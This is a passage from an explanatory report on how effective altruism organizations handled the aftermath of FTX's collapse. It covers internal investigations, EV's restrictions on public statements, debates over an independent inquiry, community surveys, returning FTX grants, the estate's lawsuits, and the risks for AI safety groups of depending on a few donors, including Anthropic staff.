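Fran rejected the explanation, replying that the man had sent the document to people outside HR from the start, so CEA couldn't treat it as just a confidential complaint. She pointed out that she couldn't have complained if a colleague hadn't told her about it. She later clarified that she thought CEA's leaders had enabled harassment through negligence and ignorance, not knowingly.

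Both sides agree that CEA failed to act, but they disagree about why. EV had designed its reforms mainly for an employee who knows about misconduct and needs a safe way to tell someone in charge. In this case, several people in charge had already read the document, including some who were supposed to receive staff reports of harassment. More contacts and anonymous forms can't help much if the contacts don't recognize misconduct in what they read. The colleague who told Fran evidently didn't trust the official channels, a problem the whistleblowing reforms were supposed to fix.

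In late October 2024, Robinson wrote that EV had stopped regularly reminding staff of such policies while it was busy with the breakup, and that he expected CEA to do better once it was independent. The timing is also awkward because the document reached him within weeks of that statement.

Fran concluded that CEA didn't have a policy problem, since the earlier policy already set out what people should do. Her argument is mostly persuasive, though a more specific rule might have helped. She suggested one in reply to another reader's comment: HR could have stopped the document from spreading, asked the man to resubmit his complaint without the private material, and handled his conduct toward her separately. One case can't show how often CEA mishandles complaints. The outside investigations and the appeal to the board eventually led to a remedy, but only after she had given up her job.

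### Would more experience have helped?

Some readers blamed the failure on managers with too little experience outside the movement. Others said people didn't need experience to see that the document was unacceptable. Robinson had argued in 2024 that EA organizations overvalued intelligence and commitment to the movement's goals relative to training and experience.

He didn't think this applied equally to every job. Someone who compares causes for a grantmaker needs to share its unusual values, or she will compare them by the wrong standard. An accountant doesn't need to share them, because good bookkeeping is much the same everywhere and a clever amateur is unlikely to improve on it. He put lawyers in between. During the crisis, EV's outside lawyers varied widely in quality and often gave broader advice than necessary. He thought a charity needed a lawyer on staff who understood its goals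 well enough to question such advice.

A colleague who had agreed with Robinson, and wanted EV to hire more experts from outside the movement, tried to prove the point with a spreadsheet. He listed all the major problems he knew EV had faced and noted whether outside experts had helped. To his dismay, the outside experts had done better than effective altruists in some cases and worse in about as many others. Another colleague had tried something similar and also got mixed results. Robinson replied that their views might be compatible, since he only wanted EV to value expertise more than it had, and agreed that commitment mattered more in some jobs.

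The spreadsheet is a useful check on the idea that EV only needed to hire professionals, but it is weak evidence about what experience is worth. Its author didn't publish it, so nobody else could see how he had judged each case. One reader suggested that EV might have called in many of the experts only after insiders had created problems that anyone would have struggled to fix. A list of major problems also leaves out the ones that somebody prevented. For example, it would not have shown the benefit of an experienced accountant if one had stopped EV's projects in 2022 from spending money that FTX had only promised.

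## Accountability: investigations and silence

Accountability means finding out what happened, saying so and accepting the consequences. Governance reform changes how an organization will make decisions in future. Either can happen without the other. By late 2024 Effective Ventures had made many reforms, but it had said much less about how leading effective altruists came to trust and promote Bankman-Fried.

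### The Mintz investigation

Shortly after FTX collapsed, EV hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX and Alameda. Halperin (2023), who led the work, had spent 11 years as a federal prosecutor in the office that prosecuted Bankman-Fried. His team reviewed tens of thousands of documents and interviewed dozens of people. They finished in September 2023, and on 13 December Robinson announced that Mintz had found no evidence that any EV employee, project leader or trustee knew of the fraud.

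Testimony at the criminal trial that fall was consistent with this. Halperin reports that Ellison, Wang and Singh all said that only the three of them and Bankman-Fried had known. The three witnesses had no obvious reason to protect EV.

Robinson later explained that EV had wanted an investigation to prepare for a possible claim from the FTX estate and to show the Charity Commission that it was dealing with its own problems. Its leaders also wanted to know whether anyone at EV had done something that should disqualify them from an influential position. The published finding only partly answers that last question, because a trustee could have ignored every complaint about Bankman-Fried's honesty and still have known nothing about the fraud.

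People outside EV can't tell how far Mintz looked beyond the crime. Rebecca Kagan, a former trustee of EV US, called the investigation narrow and said it mainly concerned EV's legal exposure. Rob Bensinger, who was pressing on the movement's forum for a wider inquiry, at first described it similarly. He later said he might have overstated this, because Mintz may also have looked at matters such as conflicts of interest.

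EV didn't publish the details. Robinson said that people had spoken in confidence and that publication could waive legal privilege, the right to keep communications with one's lawyers out of court. The legal fees for the investigation and related work came to more than $750,000, not counting staff time.

One forum reader still found the investigation reassuring, arguing that leaders with a lot to hide would have been foolish to hire investigators, because anyone who saw Mintz's findings could have leaked them. This is a fair argument against a large conspiracy, but it is less persuasive about ordinary bad judgment, which people are less likely to risk their jobs to expose.

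### EV's restrictions on public statements

In November 2022 EV began requiring its staff and trustees to get central approval before speaking publicly about FTX, even in a forum post or on a podcast. It relaxed the rule slightly in late December. From February 2023 staff and trustees needed approval only to discuss EV's legal structure or its relationship with FTX. By October 2024 the rule covered only EV's legal structure and the details and legal implications of the FTX settlement.

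EV's lawyers had repeatedly and strongly advised it to say little. If a trustee wrote "we should have asked more questions" as an honest reflection, a lawyer for the FTX estate might quote it as an admission. EV also didn't know all the facts. Even working out how much FTX money it held took time, because that depended on which companies counted as part of FTX, which EV charity had the money and how much the projects had already spent.

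Having two charities in two countries made this harder. British law protects fewer communications as privileged than American law does, and Americans sue more readily, so a document the two charities shared might get only the weaker British protection and still end up in an American lawsuit. Individuals also had reason to worry. One commenter pointed out that Alameda's bankruptcy estate had sued Beckstead in a case that lasted until early 2024.

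Robinson joined after EV had adopted the policy and mostly deferred to colleagues who knew more about it. He wrote in October 2024 that they had been fairly confident it was too strict, but struggled to work out which parts they could safely drop. The few people who could have revised it were busy with other emergencies and kept underestimating how long the legal proceedings would last. Even after EV relaxed the rules, some employees stayed quiet because they were confused or scared.

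MacAskill tried several times to post something about FTX, but EV's lawyers strongly advised EV not to let him. He published his reflections in April 2024, almost a year and a half after the collapse. Kagan and another trustee had meant to explain the policy publicly, but both resigned first. Robinson planned to finish their drafts but then prioritized other work.

Robinson thought the policy had "seriously worsened community sense-making post-FTX" and reduced trust in prominent effective altruists and their institutions. But he was very unsure whether adopting it had been a mistake, since it might have spared people undeserved lawsuits.

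The strict rule seems reasonable for the first few weeks, when EV faced a large claim and didn't know what its own people had done. EV's failure to explain the rule is harder to excuse. It could have said more about what staff weren't allowed to discuss, why, and when it would review the restrictions, without revealing anything about FTX. Silence also protected EV from lawsuits at the expense of outsiders, who wanted to know whether they could still trust the movement's leaders.

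### The op-ed

Around the time of Bankman-Fried's sentencing in March 2024, Robinson published a *Washington Post* op-ed headlined "Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist who wasn't." Some forum users thought it was a sensible way to draw attention to EV's reforms, but others downvoted the post about it. Users also discussed whether the headline meant that Bankman-Fried had only ever pretended to be an effective altruist or that he had stopped being one by the end. One commenter noted that Robinson might not have written the headline.

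The second reading is easier to defend. According to *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF*, an anonymous forum post from July 2024, Bankman-Fried worked for CEA, served on its board, and was one of 80,000 Hours' four largest donors around 2017, before he founded Alameda. The post also said he had given at least a tenth of all the money 80,000 Hours raised in its first six years, and complained that the organization had never mentioned these early donations in its public reflections on FTX. It is fair to say that he betrayed the movement's principles, but if he was never an effective altruist, it matters more why so many of its leaders thought he was.

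In the op-ed, Robinson also wrote that "we" had "reformed the governance of our organization, replacing leadership on the board and the staff." Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, said the part about staff seemed "straightforwardly false." He had asked repeatedly and knew of nobody in a leadership job fired over FTX, though he allowed a small chance that he had missed someone. EV had hired new executives, and many of its trustees had left, but a newspaper reader would probably have concluded that people had lost their jobs because of mistakes over FTX.

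### Why Kagan resigned

One of those departures, Kagan's from the board of EV US in 2023, was a protest. *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board* attributed her decision to disagreements with the boards' "strategy and approach during the past few months" and added that she planned to say more in public.

About a year later, by early April 2024, she explained in *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* that she had resigned over significant disagreements with EV's board and the movement's leaders, particularly about what they did before and after the FTX crisis. She said some leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried, promoted him as a good person and tied the community to FTX, and that after the fraud came out they "were uninterested in reforms or investigations." She hadn't written earlier partly because it would have had serious downsides for her and she didn't think it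 would make a difference.

Kagan supported the decisions to repay the FTX estate and break up EV. She also wanted outsiders to investigate the community's mistakes over FTX and publish their findings, and she wanted clarity about who, if anyone, leads effective altruism and what they are responsible for.

Robinson agreed that responsibility was unclear, because many people had shared in the decisions and some of the mistakes were failures to act. A commenter who had worked on the study of possible reforms gave the example of investigating FTX. He doubted that any EA group outside FTX would have accepted responsibility for even a $60,000 investigation. He had the impression that Open Philanthropy didn't consider this its job and that CEA was too biased because it was receiving FTX funding.

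Kagan had seen EV's response from the inside, so her criticism deserves more weight than an outsider's. But she didn't name the leaders she had in mind or describe particular decisions, which makes her charges hard to check. She offered to discuss them with people individually.

### The calls for a public inquiry

In November 2023, Wise, Gooen and Donald listed a comprehensive investigation of the movement's ties to FTX among the projects they wanted to see but lacked the capacity to carry out. In April 2024, Bensinger asked on the forum why nobody had done one. Someone involved in the movement's response told him that leaders had been short of time, lawyers were advising people not to talk, and old confidentiality agreements covered some of the meetings. Many leaders also thought they already knew what had happened and didn't find it very interesting.

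A CEA employee also warned him that, while its inquiry was open, the Charity Commission might misread frank self-criticism as evidence of something worse. That reason for waiting no longer applied after the inquiry ended in May.

*We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF*, posted in July 2024, gave a good example of what an investigation might clear up. The *New Yorker* had reported that in July 2022 someone warned a private Slack group of EA leaders that a person in government was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime. The message called this a "major PR vulnerability" for the movement. A member of the group remembered "surprisingly little engagement." MacAskill told the magazine he didn't recall seeing such warnings. According to the post, two years later no leader had publicly said who saw the message or whether anyone acted on it.

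The warning came while the Future Fund was giving away large sums and MacAskill was about to publish a book. A report of an investigation doesn't prove a crime, and the person who posted the warning seems to have been worried mainly about publicity, but the leaders could at least have asked what the investigation was about.

MacAskill has said he heard about the dispute at Alameda only afterward, but TIME reported that people from the firm had warned him about Bankman-Fried in the weeks before the confrontation in April 2018. A dated email, if one survives, could resolve the conflict fairly easily.

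The post's author didn't claim that any leader should have discovered the fraud, and thought it incredibly unlikely. Even so, much of the argument against an inquiry concerned fraud detection. Under *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV*, one commenter compared the movement to a bank that hopes its executives will hear rumors of theft. If money went missing, the commenter argued, the bank should adopt proper controls rather than study how to respond better to rumors. These could include some of the controls in Sarbanes-Oxley, the American law that tightened financial reporting at public companies after the Enron scandal.

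Habryka replied that the movement still relied on rumors, and that people would be more willing to replace that system once they saw exactly how it had failed. Another commenter objected to the word "rumor," because Bankman-Fried's former colleagues had described serious dishonesty they had seen firsthand. This commenter wanted to know whether any leader had thought Bankman-Fried might well be dishonest but supported him anyway because of the potential benefits. The answer would help people decide whom to trust with a leadership position, though it wouldn't help anyone catch the next fraud.

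### Robinson's case against an inquiry

In October 2024, Robinson explained why he wasn't convinced that EV or CEA should pay for something like a public investigation. He thought people wanted one for two purposes, and he doubted that it would achieve either. Some hoped to restore trust by establishing publicly who had known what, and when. Others wanted to improve the movement's practices through something like the "blameless postmortem" used in aviation, in which investigators ask why a system let a mistake do so much damage, without punishing the person who made it.

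Robinson's first reason against an investigation was that it would probably uncover little new, since courts, journalists and forum users had already published so much. This is largely true of the fraud, but less true of how EA leaders handled the warnings, which the criminal trial did not need to settle. Robinson also mentioned that some people who asked him for an investigation didn't know how much was already public. That suggests a careful summary would be useful even if it contained nothing new, and it would cost much less than an investigation.

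He also expected the people who knew the most to be the least willing to talk, because they risked lawsuits and public criticism. An investigator would have to promise them anonymity and leave out details, so readers couldn't judge whether the work had been thorough or fair. This is his best argument, since a private investigator can't compel anyone to testify. Mintz did get dozens of people to talk, but it was working for EV, which had no plans to publish what they said.

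But some useful findings don't require names. The July 2024 post suggested that an investigator could report whether several other board members or none had shared Kagan's concerns. To reduce the legal risk, one person in a forum discussion proposed a fund for people who were sued after speaking up and then cleared. Another thought a promise in advance to pay their legal fees would work better, because an opponent with a weak case could no longer use the cost of a defense to force a settlement. Neither idea would help a witness who was mainly worried about embarrassment.

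Robinson's remaining doubt was about who could investigate. He thought skeptics wouldn't believe an investigator from EV, CEA or another established EA organization. He also thought an outsider would struggle to understand the movement's unusual social dynamics and wouldn't produce anything nuanced enough to convince its members, whose standards of evidence he considered unusually high. But EV had already relied on outsiders at Mintz to examine its people's conduct, and the Charity Commission, which had no special knowledge of the movement, had found the gaps in EV's rules on conflicts of interest. A mixed team might do better, though like almost any investigation, its work wouldn't convince everybody. One forum commenter suggested sensible people from inside and outside the movement, all at some distance from the events.

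Finally, Robinson cited Mintz's $750,000 bill and thought EV and CEA had better uses for the money and time. Another inquiry with the same cost and a 20 percent chance of success would be justified only if success were worth more than $3.75 million. Nobody has estimated what restored trust is worth, so people who accept all of Robinson's facts could still disagree with his conclusion.

His argument works well against an inquiry meant to settle everything, but less well against a small one that tries to answer a few factual questions, such as what happened after the Slack warning, and reports which ones it couldn't answer. The leaders involved could also answer some of those questions themselves, since EV had lifted most of its restrictions.

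### What the surveys found

In December 2022, the research organization Rethink Priorities worked with CEA to survey 1,312 people about the crisis. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports that they rated their satisfaction with the community about half a point lower on a 10-point scale than they remembered it being before the collapse. Thirty-one percent had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, not counting those who worked for FTX or Alameda. The crisis had given 58 percent concerns about organizations such as CEA and Open Philanthropy, but only 25 percent concerns about EA's principles.

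The survey had no agree-or-disagree question about an inquiry. The closest statement was that the community should spend significant time reflecting on the crisis and responding to it, at the expense of its other priorities. Forty-seven percent agreed and 37 percent disagreed. An open question about what people wanted to happen in the next few months received 411 answers, but Rethink Priorities warned that counting unprompted mentions can greatly understate support for an idea.

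*Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, by Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, reported a smaller follow-up survey of 398 people, conducted between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024. Average satisfaction was 6.77, compared with 6.99 shortly after the collapse. Forty-six percent wanted the community to change more in response to FTX than it already had, and 26 percent didn't. Most respondents still trusted CEA, Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours, but they trusted CEA noticeably less than the other two.

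Forty-one percent agreed that the movement had a "vacuum of leadership," while 22 percent disagreed. One of the researchers put little weight on this result because the question may have led unhappy people to agree. Of the 304 respondents who gave reasons for any dissatisfaction, 20 percent named leadership as a very important one, and 13 percent named FTX.

Both surveys probably missed many people who had already left, and the second was too small to measure modest changes precisely. It opened two days before Robinson announced Mintz's findings and closed about three months before Kagan explained her resignation. Some of the 46 percent who wanted more change may have wanted a public inquiry, but they could equally have wanted new leaders or less spending on AI.

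## Risk-taking and the money for AI safety work

The money Bankman-Fried gave away involved three kinds of risk. A bold project may fail, as when a donor pays for two years of AI safety research that produces nothing useful. A venture may harm people who never agreed to the risk, as FTX harmed its customers. And a charity may depend so heavily on one donor that it has to close when he stops paying, however good its work is.

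Precautions against one kind of risk may do nothing about the others. A foundation that funds a hundred research projects can tolerate most of them failing. But if each project might hurt outsiders, funding more of them makes it more likely that someone gets hurt. Even harmless projects can all run out of money at once if they share a donor.

### The case for spending more

*Effective altruism and the current funding situation* (MacAskill, 2022), published in May 2022, made the fullest argument for spending faster. MacAskill recalled that in 2013 about a dozen people worked in CEA's first rented office, a poorly lit basement room, on starting salaries of £15,000. Since then Moskovitz and Tuna had brought about $14 billion in potential donations, and Bankman-Fried's fortune appeared even larger. MacAskill calculated that at a 5 percent return, the movement would have to give away about $2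 billion a year to stop the total from growing. Fields such as AI safety had few organizations that could use that much money well.

MacAskill called for "judicious ambition." He warned that luxury could put off the morally serious people the movement most wanted, and that grants could tempt people to believe whatever pleased the funders. Weak projects might continue for years, because a bad charity doesn't go bankrupt the way a bad company does. But he thought the movement was more likely to fail by doing too little, partly because people are rarely criticized for not founding a charity.

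In his example, a foundation makes 100 grants of $100,000 each, and 99 of them achieve nothing. The last one identifies a project that could use $100 million and do 20 percent more good per dollar than the foundation's next-best option. That discovery is worth an extra $20 million, twice what all the grants cost, so the foundation would break even if only one grant in 200 found such a project. But the foundation still needs $100 million to spend on the project, so it can't act on the discovery if it has just lost its donor.

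Recruiting looked even better. A $200 introductory retreat would pay for itself if it had more than one chance in 500,000 of inspiring a student to earn and give away $100 million, and MacAskill thought the real chance was far higher. He said he was setting aside the risk of harm. He could not have known that the recruit who made the odds look so good would also do the movement the most damage.

MacAskill wrote that a company can generally do no worse than go bankrupt, while a project meant to do good can do almost unlimited harm. But a bankruptcy can ruin a company's customers as well as its owners. He advised people to discuss their plans widely and follow the median opinion, and thought that effective altruists were usually too cautious already. The advice is sensible for someone planning a research project, but less useful against a businessman who hides what he is doing.

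MacAskill also wrote that funding might fall by a lot over the next five years, "especially if FTX crashes." But he took FTX's growth mainly as evidence that more large donors would follow, because a second huge fortune made it seem less likely that Moskovitz and Tuna were a fluke. Two fortunes are a small sample, though, and one depended heavily on Facebook's share price and the other on crypto. He recommended less extravagance and more independent thinking, but said nothing about charities building up reserves.

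### Fast grants from one fortune

The Future Fund put this ambition into practice by giving budgets to part-time grantmakers, called "regrantors". FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) describes budgets that typically ran from $250,000 to a few million dollars, to spend over about six months. The first group had 21 members, and by April there were more than a hundred regrantors, some with budgets as small as $100,000. They sent their choices to the fund's staff, who checked for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually decided within 72 hours.

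The fund also held a three-week open call for applications. It received over 1,700 proposals and funded 69 of them, about 4 percent. So money was not available to everyone who asked, contrary to what people said at the time.

By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 were for AI, worth about $20 million. Regrantors accounted for $31 million and the open call for $27 million. The fund's small staff chose the remaining $73 million or so, more than half the total, in a fairly ordinary way, by backing projects they already knew about. They judged that the open call had gone somewhat worse than they expected and decided not to repeat it soon, an appropriate response to an experiment with uncertain projects.

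The regranting program, which MacAskill thought would help to diversify funding, spread decisions among many people, and an applicant rejected by one regrantor could try another. But the regrantors' money all came from one man, and they all lost their budgets when FTX failed.

### Objections in the spring of 2022

Many people were uncomfortable with the new money. *I feel anxious that there is all this money around* was written by someone who had lived on about $12,000 a year for several years after university and found it surreal to consider applying for a salary five times as high.

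In another forum post that April, a writer warned about how the spending looked and how it affected people's motives. The writer heard questions about transatlantic flights to conferences and weekend retreats for privileged students more often than the usual objections to effective altruism. The post argued that a freshman who was paid to run a student group and flown around the world would have little reason to examine the movement's ideas critically, and that some organizers weren't convinced of longtermism but worked on it because it had funding. The writer still thought most of the spending was probably worthwhile, and mainly wanted people to remember that about $5,000 could save a life elsewhere.

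A third critic was more worried about people who didn't share the movement's goals at all. The movement could survive losing half its money to them, though it would do half as much good. But they would also have reasons to hide what they were doing and push out anyone likely to expose them, until nobody could tell which projects worked. One reader doubted this, because most applicants got nothing and grantees eventually had to show results.

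A commenter under MacAskill's post made the related prediction that as more people came for the money, donors would notice and withdraw to protect their reputations, and charities would be surprised by how little of the "pledged" money they ever received. He was right that pledges were less reliable than they looked, but he expected recipients to abuse donors' trust, and in FTX's case the donor abused the recipients' trust. The other objections were also mostly about how the money would affect the people who got it, with little about where it came from.

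### What the collapse cost

The Future Fund had committed over $210 million by 1 September 2022 (ChainCatcher, *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million*, 2022). EA Forum's *Future Fund* puts the grants it made at around $100 million. If both figures are right, about half the money was never paid out. But they may not count the same things, since some grants came in installments and the larger figure includes investments. When the fund's staff resigned, they apologized that it might be unable to honor many of its promises (Binance, 2022).

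*The New York Times* found that FTX and its associates had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organizations, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, but $500 million of that was the investment in Anthropic. The other organizations shared roughly $30 million, or less than half a million dollars each on average. Losing that much might hardly affect a university department, but it could wipe out the whole budget of a new research group with four employees.

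Some grants were much larger. Nover reports in *Hard Numbers* that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, had received $6.5 million, and that by the time of Bankman-Fried's trial FTX's new managers were considering whether they could recover it. Grantees who had already spent their money therefore had reason to worry too. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, Stern invited people who had lost funding to apply to Open Philanthropy, but it couldn't replace everything FTX had promised.

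### How long a reserve lasts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI safety group raises and spends $2 million a year, gets 60 percent of its income from one donor, and has $1 million in reserve. If that donor fails, the group loses $1.2 million a year, or $100,000 a month. If it keeps spending at the same rate, its reserve lasts ten months.

The group has to find new money or begin closing well before then, and it will be competing with everyone else the donor supported. If its remaining donors halve their gifts to help other groups that lost funding, it will run short by about $133,000 a month and its reserve will last only seven and a half months. If a bankruptcy court orders it to repay the $1.2 million that the failed donor gave last year, it will owe more than its whole reserve.

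Relying less on the donor helps as much as saving more. If he had supplied 30 percent of the group's income, the group would run short by only $50,000 a month and could last 20 months. To last that long without finding other donors, it would need to double its reserve to $2 million. Both are hard for a young organization, which may have only one donor because others haven't heard of it.

### Who should give the money back?

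Some recipients returned their money, or said they would, without waiting for a court. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group founded by Christiano, had received $1.25 million. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, so it would set aside the full amount until it could responsibly return it. ARC considered the decision unusually easy because it had spent little of the grant and other supporters were ready to replace the money. It said it might reconsider if customers unexpectedly got everything back. BERI, a charity that supports university research on existential risk, returned all its FTX funds after settlement proceedings, and EV repaid all those it had received in 2022.

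*If you received FTX grant money you should return it* demanded that all grantees give the money back. It argued that keeping the proceeds of a fraud amounted to approving of it, and accused grantees of asking only whether a court could make them pay. *IMPCO, don't injure yourself by returning FTXFF money* argued that people who had already done the work had earned their pay and could keep it. It said that someone who could no longer do the work might return part of the grant once it was clear that the money would reach FTX customers, but should keep enough to live on for a month while looking for a job.

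Both arguments have some force, and they apply to different money. Few people would expect a cleaner at FTX's offices to pay back her wages, and a researcher who gave up another job for a one-year grant is in a fairly similar position. Keeping money for work that nobody has done is much harder to defend. Many grantees had money of both kinds. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* describes its writer's own grant of $33,000, most of which had been spent on legitimate work, with about $6,000 left. It concludes that the remainder should go to the estate or to some other good use, even though the legal deadline for reclaiming the grant had passed.

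The case for sending money to the estate weakened as the estate recovered more. In May 2024 the estate expected to pay most customers about 118 percent of their claims, according to Fortune's *FTX customers will get their money back and more* (2024). The biggest winners were investors who had bought claims cheaply, some for a few cents on the dollar, so a returned grant might enrich a hedge fund instead of helping a customer who had lost her savings. Many of the original customers were still worse off because they had missed the rise in crypto prices.

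One recipient gave his entire grant to GiveWell's top charities fund and GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor people. That makes sense if recipients shouldn't profit from a fraud, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the money still belongs to the customers.

### The estate's lawsuits

The estate had two years from the bankruptcy to sue. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explained that a grantee was probably safe after November 2024 if the estate had not filed a complaint against him and he had not signed an agreement extending the deadline. A letter demanding money didn't extend the deadline. A grantee in New Zealand replied that he wouldn't feel certain until his own country's six-year limit had passed, though he doubted that anyone would hire lawyers there to pursue a small grant.

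On 8 November 2024, just before the deadline, the estate sued several recipients. One was Goodly Labs, a nonprofit working on AI, which had received $500,000 in March 2022 and another $185,000 in the month before the bankruptcy. On 27 February 2026, Chief Judge Karen Owens of the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware mostly denied Goodly's request to dismiss the case (*Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*).

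A bankruptcy estate can recover a payment if the debtor made it to cheat creditors, or if the debtor was insolvent and received nothing of similar value in return, as with most gifts. Goodly argued that its money had come from FTX's charitable foundation, which was not bankrupt. Owens found enough in the complaint to suggest that the foundation was merely a channel, because money left FTX's companies and reached Goodly on the same day. Goodly also denied that the grants had anything to do with the fraud. Owens answered that generous donations improved Bankman-Fried's image, which could have helped him attract investors and hide what he was doing.

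The judge dismissed one claim, that Goodly had unjustly enriched itself, because the estate had not alleged that Goodly knew of the fraud or did anything wrong. At this stage a judge has to assume that the estate's allegations are true, so Goodly could still win. But the ruling shows that a grantee can accept a gift in good faith, spend it exactly as promised, and still face a lawsuit more than two years later.

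The estate also sued Manifold Markets on 8 November 2024 for about $508,000, according to OffshoreAlert's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Manifold Markets Inc* (2024). In July 2025 it added the charity now called Manifund to the case and raised its demand to at least $1,508,000. The case was still unresolved when Piancey reported this in September 2026. The new demand is nearly four times the roughly $400,000 that Chen said Manifund had free to spend, so losing could close the charity even if most of its donors forgave it for hiring Ellison.

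### Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving

After FTX failed, Open Philanthropy had far more funding requests and less money to meet them, since Facebook's share price had fallen sharply during 2022. That November it paused most new commitments in its longtermist programs, which included AI safety. When it lifted the pause in early 2023, it required grants to have a higher expected benefit per dollar than before.

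A funder may raise its bar because it has less money, not because it has become more timid. Suppose a foundation ranks ten projects that cost $1 million each. If its budget falls from $8 million one year to $5 million the next, it can fund the best five instead of the best eight. It now rejects the sixth project, although the project is as good as before and the foundation is no more afraid of failure.

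In 2024, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, decided to stop funding several unusual areas, including the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as shrimp, and the possible moral status of digital minds. Moskovitz explained that these causes took up his attention and energy and hurt his reputation, as well as costing money. He was entitled to make this decision, and no bankruptcy estate would ask his grantees to return their grants, but some of them lost their main source of income.

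Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to Forbes India, it wanted to show that it was no longer just Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. The "co" stands for working with several donors and "efficient" for cost-effectiveness. It set up funds for particular causes that outsiders could join, and sought donors who wanted to give more than $250,000 a year. During 2025 it raised over $200 million in commitments from other wealthy people, including Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison.

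This is progress, but it helped other causes more than AI safety. The outside money helped start two funds of more than $100 million each, one to reduce lead poisoning and one to promote economic growth and abundance. AI safety groups that relied on Moskovitz and Tuna in 2022 may well still rely on them.

The couple also dealt with a conflict of interest arising from Moskovitz's 2021 investment in Anthropic, which was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025. Tuna told Forbes India that they had moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle early in 2025, both to direct any large profit to philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest." They would no longer profit personally if their grants helped Anthropic. But their philanthropy would still have more to give away if Anthropic prospered, and it funds groups that try to influence how governments regulate AI companies.

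### The wealth at Anthropic

The next large source of money for AI safety may be Anthropic's founders and employees. All seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, according to Transformer's early 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* *Forbes* estimated that each held about 1.8 percent of the company. At Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, their pledges would come to about $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had given away in its history. Many other employees have probably promised to give at least 10 percent of their income.

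Most of this money was still in unsold shares. In February Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, and in November 2026 it was still preparing to list on the stock market. The founders' pledges cover about a tenth of the company (7 × 1.8 percent × 80 percent), so their value rises or falls by about $10 billion for every $100 billion change in Anthropic's value. The founders could also take decades to give the money away, or change their minds.

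Unlike FTX, Anthropic sells a product that many people pay for. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens at the nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that charities wouldn't have to return gifts of legitimately earned shares even if the whole AI industry collapsed. So charities have much less reason to fear another fraud or round of lawsuits.

Charities could become just as dependent on Anthropic's staff, though. If fifty Anthropic employees each give a charity $20,000, its accounts show fifty separate donors, but a fall in Anthropic's share price would hurt all of them at once. It would also reduce the value of Moskovitz and Tuna's stake in the company. Splitting income between Coefficient Giving and Anthropic's staff therefore protects a charity more against one donor changing their mind than against a crash in AI shares.

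These donors also have their own interests. Anthropic's safety policy calls for reviews by independent bodies with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who now works there and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, led the writing of that policy. He has noted that Anthropic's employees could be a major source of donations for the kinds of nonprofits that might do these reviews. A reviewer that depends on those donations may hesitate to embarrass its donors, even if it owns no shares in Anthropic.

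Groups that want to stop AI development may find it harder to get money from people who earn their living from it. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organization because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Her accusation doesn't prove that motive, since funders reject most applicants and may simply think a pause is a bad idea. But outsiders can't easily rule it out, and few people in the field can judge it independently. The publication Transformer, for example, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

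Sam Anschell, who works at Coefficient Giving, has advised organizations to expect more press attention if the money arrives, and to start investing in "high-integrity conduct" now. Kaufman advised donors to give sooner, because a dollar is worth more to a charity this year if much more money will reach it next year.

That is reasonable for a donor, who loses little if the money never comes. A charity has to be more careful. If the group in the earlier example doubles its budget to $4 million because it expects gifts from Anthropic's staff, and the gifts come a year late, it runs short by $2 million a year and its $1 million reserve lasts six months. It could reduce the risk by spending extra money on things that end on their own, such as one-year fellowships, and waiting to hire permanent staff until the gifts arrive. EV's projects got into trouble in 2022 partly because they didn't wait.

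### Did caution starve useful work?

People can also take the lesson about dependence too far. FTX's customers lost their money because Bankman-Fried took it, and they would have been no better off if his foundation had reviewed its grants for six months instead of three days. If other funders responded by moving slowly and avoiding anything strange, useful research went undone for no good reason. MacAskill's warning from before the collapse applies here, because people notice a scandal much more readily than a project that never started.

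Some evidence suggests that good work was underfunded. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) described recommending grants in three rounds for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large supporter of AI safety. He struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, found plenty in 2024, and found even more in 2025, many from groups that were outgrowing what the fund could give.

This shows that there was no longer enough money for all the good projects, but not that caution was to blame. The field had grown and FTX's fortune was gone, which could also explain the shortage. Better evidence that funders were too cautious would be money they could have spent but didn't.

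Moskovitz and Tuna could probably have afforded to fund more AI safety work. According to Forbes India, they gave away more than $600 million in fiscal 2025 and had about $21 billion left, counting his personal fortune and their foundation. They gave a little under 3 percent of their wealth, less than the 5 percent return that MacAskill assumed in 2022. They say they want to give the money away as fast as they can, but that it keeps growing. Whether they should have funded more AI safety work depends on how good the rejected projects were, and on whether the money would do more good later or in another cause.

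Mowshowitz also objects to donors who insist on being the "funder of last resort," helping only when a project would otherwise be in trouble. This rewards groups for putting their best work at risk. A group with ten months of reserves looks less needy than one with two, and may lose a grant because it was careful. A donor who wants charities to survive the next collapse could instead pay for part of their reserves, although that leaves less money for research this year.

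## Organizations and companies working on AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Within months, governments, investors and the press were paying attention to AI. This makes it hard to tell which later changes at organizations working on AI were due to the FTX scandal and which were due to ChatGPT and the attention that followed it.

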